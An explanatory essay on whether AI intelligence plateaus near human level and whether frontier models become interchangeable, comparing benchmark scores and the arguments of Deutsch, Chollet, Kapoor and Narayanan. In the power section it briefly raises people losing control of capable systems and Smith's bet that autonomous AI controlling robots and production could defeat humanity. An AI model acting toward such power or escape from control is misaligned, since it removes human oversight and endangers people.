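# Does AI ability level off near human level, and would AI systems then be interchangeable?

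## What levelling off and interchangeability mean

Several writers on AI argue that general intelligence, or what anyone can achieve with it, levels off not far above human ability. If they are right, the best AI systems will end up close together on any general measure of intelligence, and their numbers, speed, cost, data and access will matter more than how intelligent each one is. Other writers expect ability to rise far past the human range. Which view is right affects how fast AI might change the world and whether a firm or state can gain a lasting advantage by building the most intelligent system.

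In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, shared first place on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index with 53 points each. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable models of their date. The index is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and gives each model a single number computed from several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Could a firm that used one of the two models have switched to the other and lost nothing? If all the best models came to have the same score on every general test, could anyone still learn anything from those scores?

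Astra and Fable 5.1 are not interchangeable, at least for some kinds of work. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about professional documents, and a model has to combine evidence from 100 PDF files. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra met every grading criterion on 33.2% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 on 26.2%. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one general score. Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee also computed the index for single subjects. In mathematics Astra set a record of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a software firm would therefore have had reason to choose different models, even though the two models' general scores were almost the same.

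The leaders have changed since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, but Artificial Analysis revises the tests in its index, so that score may not be comparable with September's 53. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* noted that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

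### Score, ability and payoff

Someone who claims that AI is levelling off may mean that a test score has stopped rising, that ability has stopped rising, or that more ability no longer achieves more in the world. Each of these can happen without the others. Here *a* is a system's ability, *s(a)* is its score on some test and *v(a)* is what it achieves in the world. The score levels off where *s(a)* barely changes as *a* grows, and real-world achievement levels off where *v(a)* barely changes as *a* grows. Ability levels off when *a* itself stops growing, whatever developers do.

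The familiar reason for a flat score is a ceiling effect: the test is too easy, and every strong system lands near the maximum. But a score can also flatten on a measure that no system is close to exhausting. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common yardstick for all AI developers in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers build a language model by first training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, a stage they call pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text that they kept out of the training. For a text of *N* tokens,

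log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum, over all tokens, of log *p*(token, given the tokens before it),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 with GPT-4 and then below 0.8, and Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

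No model can reach 0, because text is never wholly predictable, and nobody knows how low the number can go. Pachocki expects progress on it to slow as models approach that floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, the score would level off while ability grew faster. Something like this may already have happened for a different reason. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities despite being almost three years apart. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to training after the pretraining stage and to models that reason at length before they answer, neither of which perplexity measures.

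François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI, has conjectured that intelligence itself has a ceiling. He did so in a series of posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times. Chollet likens raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where past some point any further improvement is marginal. On this view, a harder test would not separate the best systems, because they would differ little in ability.

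What a system achieves can level off even if its ability never does. Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. A system could then be far more able than any person and achieve almost nothing more in that field. How much more a system achieves for each increase in ability is known as returns to intelligence.

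The length of the tasks a system can handle can also grow quickly while its score barely rises. Suppose a system gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time. It can take about 10 steps before its chance of a run without errors falls below 90%. At 99.9% it can take about 105, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it handle tasks about ten times as long.

### Comparable, replaceable, additive

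Economists call a good fungible when any unit can replace any other, as with money or grain of the same grade. Intelligence would be fungible if a unit from one system could replace a unit from another. That could still mean three things.

Interchangeability could mean that scores are comparable, so that the same score means the same performance for any system. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's private test text and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Other developers split it differently and use different test texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief warned that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

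Comparable scores also need a margin of error. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into Elo ratings. In the week of 16 to 22 November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1520, and Fable 5.2, the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, came seventh with 1503. On an Elo scale, a model *d* points ahead should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 7 points therefore means winning 51% of the time, and a lead of 24 points, the gap between first and seventh place, means about 53%. IT之家 adds that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, and that the votes measure what users like rather than what a model can do. The two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 on the ECI calls for similar caution. Epoch AI has since moved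 the index to a Bayesian statistical model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) argues that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

Fungible could also mean replaceable, so that a user can swap one system for another and lose nothing that matters for the work. Rao comes close to this meaning in *Commodity Intelligence*, where he likens language models to portfolios of coal, gold and potatoes, whose components differ in value and grade but are "fundamentally fungible". His reason is that the information in the models is mostly common knowledge from public text. But two models with the same information may still differ in how well they use it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2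 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, so a software firm could not safely replace its current model with the overall winner.

Or it could mean that many copies of a weaker system can replace one better system. Quality here means how able one copy is, and quantity means how many copies run and how fast. Smith regards quantity as the most obvious advantage of machines over people, because a firm that builds more data centres can run more agents at once. Whether quantity makes up for quality depends on the job. A hundred copies can check a thousand contracts about a hundred times as fast as one. On a single hard problem, if each copy has an independent chance *p* of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of *n* copies finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, a hundred copies succeed about 87% of the time, provided that someone can recognise the right answer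 among the wrong ones. If *p* is zero, adding copies doesn't help. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than the formula assumes.

None of these senses implies the next. Two systems may be perfect one-for-one substitutes for each other even though no number of copies of either would match a third system that is better than both.

### The argument in five steps

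Put together, the case for interchangeable AI runs as follows.

1. Intelligence, or the payoff from it, levels off not far above human level.
2. The leading AI systems reach that level.
3. Their scores on any general measure of intelligence therefore converge.
4. The measure no longer separates them.
5. Other resources (the number of copies, speed, cost, data, access) decide what each system can do.

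Much of the interest in step 1 comes from how it would affect the course and speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A ceiling on ability would leave AI less room to improve.

Step 3 is better supported by the version of step 1 in which ability itself has a ceiling. Systems that reach the ceiling are equally able, so no fair test will separate them, however hard it is. In the other version only the payoff levels off, so one system may be much more able than another but do no better in certain fields. The two would then score the same on results in those fields, such as accuracy in forecasting elections, but a test of abstract problem-solving would still separate them.

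The five steps also don't establish that one system can replace another. That would require a measure that captures everything relevant to the work. If an index averages two subjects, a system with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering ties at 167 with a system that scores 167 in both, even though their abilities differ. A tie at the maximum is better evidence, because a system can only get full marks on such an index by getting full marks on every part of it. Two systems at the top must therefore match in everything the index covers, but they can still differ in what it leaves out. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz credits GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence and very low wisdom, in that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. An index made up of hard problems with clear instructions would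 not measure that weakness.

Psychologists face a version of the same difficulty with people. Their general factor, or *g*, is a single number, extracted statistically, that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different mental tests. In the standard hierarchy, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) sets out, *g* stands at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning come below it, and dozens of narrow abilities lie at the bottom. A simple form of the model gives person *i* on test *j* the score

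*x*(*i*, *j*) = *λ*(*j*) × *g*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *j*),

where *λ*(*j*) is how heavily the test depends on the general factor and *e*(*i*, *j*) is everything particular to that person on that test, luck included. Now suppose that all the leading AI systems reach the same ceiling in *g*. The first term is then the same for all of them on any given test, and whatever differences remain come from *e*. Convergence in general ability would thus leave a buyer with only the particular strengths and weaknesses to choose by, and it would do nothing to remove them.

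It is also an open question whether a single number can measure both machines and people. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, set out to define one for arbitrary machines. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether the human *g* is universal. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and its context.

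Step 5 requires only that scores be close enough for other factors to decide which system people choose, not that there be an exact ceiling, and there are already signs of this. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. Still, most buyers would choose a system that cost a twentieth as much even if it scored 5.5 points lower. In Mowshowitz's account of the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum effort setting, but at a somewhat lower setting the leading models all tie at 62. Part of Fable's lead therefore comes from extra computation, so the index scores already reflect the amount of computation used as well as the quality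 of the model.

Different writers hold different steps. Chollet proposes the ability version of step 1, and he doubts that machines' other advantages matter much, since people can get most of the benefit of greater speed and memory from external tools. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the payoff version, but only for some fields, and they grant that AI has far surpassed people in chess. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that present systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their argument supports a form of step 2 and does not depend on a ceiling. Smith thinks step 1 is possible but that nobody can confirm it yet, and he relies mainly on step 5. Even if machines never become much smarter than people, he expects large gains from running many copies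 and feeding them more data than people could handle. Rao's comparison with coal and potatoes doesn't require a ceiling either. If developers all train on much the same public text, their models could become interchangeable at any level of ability, even while that level is still rising.

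## The argument that minds have a ceiling near human level

David Deutsch and François Chollet each argue that no machine will far exceed people in intelligence itself. Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand. Chollet argues that a learner can get only so much out of what it sees, and that smart people already get most of it. Both expect machines to be faster and to remember more, but answer that people can get speed and memory from tools.

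### People as universal explainers

Deutsch starts from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Such a machine is called universal, or Turing-complete, and an ordinary laptop is one except that its memory is finite. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes many systems that improved gradually until one small change gave them every capability of their kind. He calls this a jump to universality and, according to the Times Higher Education review of the book, regards it as a seminal moment in human culture. He thinks that the human mind made such a jump too. According to a summary on the website Fourmilab, people are "universal explainers", able in principle to explain everything, either by conjecture and criticism or by building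 the tools they need.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch argued that the brain is Turing-complete, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, within the limits of its speed and memory. He added that people can extend both, because whatever technology lets another being think faster can also speed up human thought. He then considered whether mathematical insight, or love, might depend on special-purpose hardware, a part of the brain that somebody lacks. That part would exchange electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so fitting a device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would give that person the missing capacity.

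The remaining possibility is that the limit lies in software, and some ideas are beyond the human mind whatever hardware supports it. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies in his book that if people lack only speed or memory, computers will supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no automation could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that a generally intelligent AI would be capable of the same kinds of thought as a person, including science, art, love and moral choice.

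This conclusion would hold even if the AI did a century of physics in an afternoon. If Deutsch is right, two AI systems with general intelligence can differ only in how fast they run, how much they can hold in memory and what they have learned so far. Step 5 of the argument for interchangeable AI relies on much the same resources. But two systems that differ in these ways would still score differently on a timed test, so his view gives no reason to expect their scores to converge.

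### The same range at a different cost

Universality concerns what a machine can compute if it has as long as it needs. A chip that performs a trillion arithmetic operations a second and a clerk who does one a second with pencil and paper can run the same programs, but a program that requires a trillion operations takes the chip one second and the clerk about 32,000 years. Deutsch accepts this, and told Patel that people could not solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe.

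*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, compares his position to the claim that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable, which is false because every real computer has finite memory and speed. The comparison refutes the inference from universality to equal performance, but Deutsch's argument about AI depends only on the weaker conclusion that all minds have the same range.

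A harder problem for Deutsch is the gap between a brain and the mind that runs on it. Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that such a large group cannot all have defective hardware, so the difference must be in their software, meaning what they have learned and are ready and willing to learn. He gave the example of relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel countered that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which a difference in hardware would easily explain. Deutsch answered that such studies cannot control for every way adults treat children differently.

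Even if Deutsch is right about the survey, a difference in software alone can keep one universal brain far behind another for a lifetime. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, apes have adequate hardware but still don't do physics. If a difference in software can separate people from apes, the universality of the human brain cannot rule out a similar difference between AI and people.

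Deutsch has to answer that there is no further step to take, because apes cannot explain anything and people can already explain anything explicable. His argument therefore depends on the ability to explain being all or nothing, a view he holds only tentatively in the book. He finds it conceivable that universality comes in several levels, but knows of no plausible argument that it does. His dilemma for Rees also leaves out the possibility that an explanation exists and involves nothing supernatural, but has too many interlocking parts for any human mind to grasp.

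### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet's argument doesn't need people to be universal. It grows out of the definition in his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which separates intelligence from skill. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to learn anything else, because its developers supplied the knowledge or the practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a given task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that it did not know in advance. In simplified form,

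intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is harder the less a task resembles a system's past experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet kept to this view in his conversation with Patel, *Francois Chollet*, where he argued that a language model that stores more knowledge and patterns becomes more skilful and useful but no more intelligent.

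In posts from March 2026, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The bound follows from the definition if we assume that mastering an unfamiliar task always requires some information. The ratio's denominator then has a minimum for each task, so the ratio has a maximum. The definition doesn't imply his further claim that smart people are already fairly near the maximum, and it doesn't support his point about external tools.

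A guessing game shows how such a bound works. Exactly one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is true, and a learner may ask yes-or-no questions to find it. The answers to *n* questions can distinguish at most 2^*n* hypotheses, and 2^10 is 1,024. A lucky guess can end the game early, but methods that allow for one take longer when the guess fails, and no method averages fewer than 10 questions. The best method is to halve the remaining hypotheses each time, which takes 10. On average, a learner who tries the hypotheses one by one needs about 512 questions, and one whose questions always split the remaining hypotheses roughly one-fifth to four-fifths needs about 14. Switching from the first of these methods to the second therefore saves about 498 questions, and any further improvement can save only about 4 more.

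If smart people resemble the learner who needs 14, no future machine can beat them by more than a factor of 1.4 at this game. The same would be true of two AI systems near the bound, which bears on whether they are interchangeable, because the developer of the slightly worse learner could make up the difference by collecting 40% more data. How much that matters depends on how hard each answer is to get. Four extra database queries take almost no time or money, but if each question is a year-long clinical trial, the better learner finishes four years sooner.

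### How near people are to the bound

The figure of 10 depends on all the hypotheses being equally likely. Suppose that they aren't, and that a learner knows there is a 90% chance that the true one is among a particular four. It first asks whether the truth is one of those four. If the answer is yes, it needs two more questions, and if not, about ten more. Its average is

1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.8 questions.

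A learner who ignores this information and still takes 14 questions now uses almost four times as many as necessary. Using the better prior also adds few questions if the prior is wrong. If all 1,024 hypotheses were in fact equally likely, the same strategy would take about 11 questions.

Chollet could reply that a learner with a better prior is merely better informed, since his definition of intelligence subtracts prior knowledge when comparing systems. But that applies to innate knowledge about the world, such as how objects behave. His paper treats built-in assumptions about *how to learn*, such as an expectation that the world has a modular and hierarchical structure, as part of intelligence itself. A machine with better assumptions about how to learn would therefore be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, and the bound doesn't imply that evolution gave people the best ones. Better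 priors have also mattered a great deal in practice. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually all realistic domains, including chess. The gains have come from priors, heuristics and shortcuts that shrink the search.

Chollet's claim that an optimum exists is better supported. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as possible, gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as evidence comes in and plans for the highest expected reward. Its method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, makes the fewest mistakes on average across all those environments. But AIXI is incomputable, so real systems can only approach it, and the theory doesn't show how close people are. Genewein and colleagues think AI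 is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems.

The distance to the optimum is easy to calculate in the guessing game because the probabilities are given, but nobody knows the right probabilities for the problems people meet in life. A machine that learned everything people learn from a tenth of the data would prove that much better learning is possible, but the lack of such a machine would not prove that it isn't. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that average people had scored about 85% on ARC, his collection of unfamiliar puzzles, when language models did badly on it. AI systems have since passed that score on the original test. Even when people were ahead, their lead did not show how far they were from the optimum. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, bases a test of AI models on the mathematics of optimal inference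 instead of on human answers. Testing Chollet's claim would require a scale of roughly that kind, applied to people.

The argument for a ceiling near human level would also need a list of the tasks it applies to. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell's reply to Chollet's posts, appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem. Towell argues that evolution fitted people to problems of moderate size that break into a few parts, such as keeping track of a small social group, and that people may be far from optimal on everything else. Chollet's 2019 paper gives examples. People find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules. People also pack two-dimensional shapes well, pack three-dimensional ones much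 less well, and can hardly deal with four dimensions.

Towell goes too far when he concludes that there is no best shape for intelligence. Once someone assigns a weight to each kind of problem, there is a best learner for that mixture, as AIXI is for its own weighting. But his main point holds, because people could be close to the best learner for one mixture and far from the best for another.

In a 2019 paper, Chollet saw "no *a priori* reason" to take human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and wrote that people might build systems more intelligent than themselves. His later posts don't strictly contradict this, since they concede that smart people haven't quite reached the bound. But the claim that people are *near* it is new, and the 2019 paper gives no grounds for it. The paper also conflicts with Deutsch's view, because it presents human intelligence as broad but highly specialised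 rather than universal. Chollet's and Deutsch's arguments therefore can't be combined into a stronger one.

### Whether tools make up the difference

Deutsch and Chollet both grant that machines have advantages over people, but their arguments depend on tools cancelling those advantages. Tools clearly do this in much ordinary work. Almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but people can use a calculator. Similarly, the clerk facing 32,000 years of arithmetic can buy the chip to do it.

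The clerk can get the right answer from the chip without understanding it. Suppose the program is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The clerk could follow every instruction correctly and obtain the right shape, but have no idea why the protein folds that way. Deutsch can respond that understanding is itself a computation, so extra memory would bring understanding too if it were built into the clerk's brain rather than kept on paper. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that such a radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence. If that is right, Deutsch has shown what people with augmented brains could understand, but people as they are now may still have a ceiling.

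Towell explains why paper can't fully make up for people's limited working memory. They can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but a person still has to relate them a few at a time, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together.

An artificial case shows how far this argument reaches. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of 500 switches are on. If the switches are set at random, the positions of any 499 give no clue to whether the lamp is lit, so someone who studies seven at a time will never find a pattern. Yet once anyone guesses the rule, a child with a notebook can check it switch by switch. People can therefore get around a small working memory by guessing when the rule is short. Towell's argument is much stronger for regularities that have no short statement. Noah Smith, in the essay that Asia Times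 republished, calls these "cloud laws", patterns that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse for any one person to grasp or pass on. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind it with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently, though no one could state what they had learned. Smith writes that if much of the world is like this, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with older tools could approach what AI can do in science.

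A defender of the ceiling may want to count AlphaFold and the language models as human tools too, since people built them. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could then match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and handing it the task. To avoid this, they set a fixed standard: a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A machine could disprove the ceiling by meeting a fixed standard like this, but not if every future AI counts as a human tool.

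## The argument that the world limits what intelligence can do

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think that in many fields trained people already do about as well as anything could.

### Few tasks are like chess

Kapoor and Narayanan grant that people have limits, especially in speed. Machines dominate chess for this reason, and a person teamed with one can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they argue that most work doesn't require long, fast calculations or quick reactions. When a job does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

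They therefore predict that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. They expect many other tasks to have a high irreducible error, which they define as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon". They believe that people already perform close to that limit.

They name two such areas. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

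The words about self-interest exclude most existing persuasion experiments. In a 2024 study by Mary Phuong and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Doing very well on both tests would not show that an AI can talk anyone into something dangerous.

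The word "meaningfully" leaves more room for dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the events she calls 80% likely happen.) If a machine beat people only because it was better calibrated, both sides could claim to have been right.

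### Intelligence and power

Kapoor and Narayanan think that much of the literature on superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Kapoor and Narayanan count AI among those tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

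That general claim is hard to test, for the same reason that Genewein and colleagues set a fixed standard for superintelligence. The two predictions are easier to test because the people in them have only simple tools.

How much a lead in intelligence matters depends on how much power the system has. A brilliant system that can only answer questions has less power than a mediocre one that can move a bank's money. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that greater capability will bring a system more power, and that more power will lead to people losing control of it. They want to keep capable systems from gaining that much power. People who expect superintelligence tend to think this is impossible, and instead try to make sure that powerful systems won't act against human interests.

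AI could become powerful even if its ability to forecast were limited. Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that people came to dominate the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory. He bets that AI with lasting autonomy, good robots and control of its own production chain could defeat humanity without being better than people at every mental task.

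In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan later called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 2025 essay had mentioned this possibility but described a gradual increase in automation as more likely. The condition makes little difference to the argument about elections, because if chance decides part of the result, even a system that has improved itself can't predict that part.

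### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

The investor Clifford Sosin reaches a similar conclusion. Smith quotes him at length in his July 2026 Noahpinion essay, later republished by Asia Times. Sosin pictures human knowledge as "a thin scatter of facts about the world", with reasoning filling the space between them. A smarter reasoner fills this space faster and better but "doesn't produce new facts". In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, the space between facts is fairly smooth and people can check the answers, so a good reasoner can work out a lot from a few facts. *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, a commentary on Sosin's essay, contrasts these fields with biology, materials, economies and ecosystems, where reasoning can't replace experiments.

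Two episodes in astronomy support him. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, which he called Vulcan, but it does not exist. His reasoning was much the same both times, and only observation could show which prediction was right.

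Sosin is right that facts must come from the world, but how many facts a problem requires depends on how good the reasoner is. Astronomers had known about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. He learned more from the existing measurements than anyone had before. A better reasoner can also make better choices about what to measure next. In the last section's guessing game, choosing better questions was enough to cut the number needed from about 512 to 10.

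Smith also argues that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely advanced model with infinite computing power can't extract more than the data contain, and people can measure only so much of the world. He suggests that people may already be close to the maximum at finding patterns in sparse data. He writes that AI will surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics but may never be much better than the most thoughtful people at deciding where to have lunch.

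### What better measurement buys

Collecting more data may not help much either, because of chaos. In a chaotic system a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in the forecast, even if nothing in the system happens by chance. Suppose that the error grows at a constant rate and that a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size that the user can tolerate. Then

horizon = (1/growth rate) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

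In an imaginary climate, errors double every day, a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. Her error reaches that size after five doublings, so she can forecast five days ahead. If she cuts her initial error a thousandfold, she gains ln(1,000)/ln 2 days, or about 10 days. Another thousandfold cut adds about 10 more. To forecast a year ahead, she would have to make her original measurement about 10^108 times as precise.

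A farmer planning next week's work would have good reason to prefer an AI system that could measure this weather a thousand times as precisely as another. But the two systems would be interchangeable for planning a harvest two months away, because neither could usefully predict that day's weather.

A reader commenting on Noahpinion points out that some hard computing problems give similarly poor returns. In many planning and scheduling problems, the work of finding a perfect solution can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. Another reader replies that engineers routinely solve very large problems of this type because the cases they meet in practice are often much easier than the worst ones.

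How much further ahead a better measurement lets us predict also depends on how fast errors grow, which varies enormously between systems. If errors double every year instead of every day, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by ten years. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) dismisses predicting who will be president of the United States in 25 years as far-fetched, but finds it less far-fetched to predict things that change slowly, such as national borders, the spread of nuclear weapons or countries' rankings by GDP. Forecasts of this kind can be too easy, because anyone who assumes that nothing will change does well, so intelligence can contribute most to questions that are neither hopeless nor obvious.

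The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the system works and is wrong only about its starting point. Nobody understands elections or economies that well, so a better model of how they work could improve forecasts far more than slightly more precise data would. The ten-day result therefore can't show that political forecasters have little left to gain.

### Control without long prediction

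People can often control a system that they can't predict. Suppose that any deviation from the right temperature in a chemical plant doubles every day. An operator who brings the temperature back to within 0.1 degrees of the target each morning can keep it within 0.2 degrees indefinitely, even though she couldn't predict what it would be after a month without corrections. Being able to predict only a short time ahead may therefore matter very little when the goal is to control the system rather than forecast it.

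One of Smith's readers uses this point against him. Engineers run most machines with PID controllers, which measure how far something is from its target and correct it by simple rules, without a deep understanding of the machine. The reader argues that intelligence adds little if simple rules are enough, and considers the gains from AI in controlling fusion reactors marginal. Another reader, who has a doctorate in control theory, objects that many common methods rely on an explicit model of the system. Smith replies by asking why nobody ever managed to simulate natural language with simple feedback rules.

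Unlike forecasting, control also requires the ability to act on the system faster than errors grow. An AI company can't make daily adjustments to a foreign election, however good its model. Where control is possible, the benefit therefore depends on having sensors and the authority to act, as well as on having the more intelligent system.

### How near the floor people are

Kapoor and Narayanan's definition attributes irreducible error to the phenomenon itself, but the lowest error a forecaster can reach also depends on what she knows. For example, a bag might hold two bent coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If someone draws one at random and tosses it, a forecaster who can't see which coin it is will be wrong half the time, however intelligent she is. If she can see which it is, she will be wrong only 10% of the time.

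Kapoor and Narayanan draw much the same distinction elsewhere in their essay. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0 or 100%, and further measurements settled which. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, Kapoor and Narayanan think most of the uncertainty comes from the future itself and that more observation probably won't remove it. An election involves both kinds of uncertainty. A candidate may fall ill the week before, which nobody could have known, but many voters decide months earlier and tell someone how they will vote.

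A machine that could read every local newspaper and poll in a country might therefore have a lower floor than a team of people who can't. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that a good team already reads what matters most, and that much of the rest is private or uncollected. That may be true of a presidential election, which thousands of people study, but it is less plausible for the many smaller questions that few people have studied even briefly.

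Difficult data could also explain why people long outdid machines at geopolitical forecasting. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call the field "algorithm-unfriendly" because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. Earlier algorithms could have failed for these reasons even if human forecasts were far from the best possible. A language model can read a news report without anyone first turning it into numbers, so part of this obstacle may disappear.

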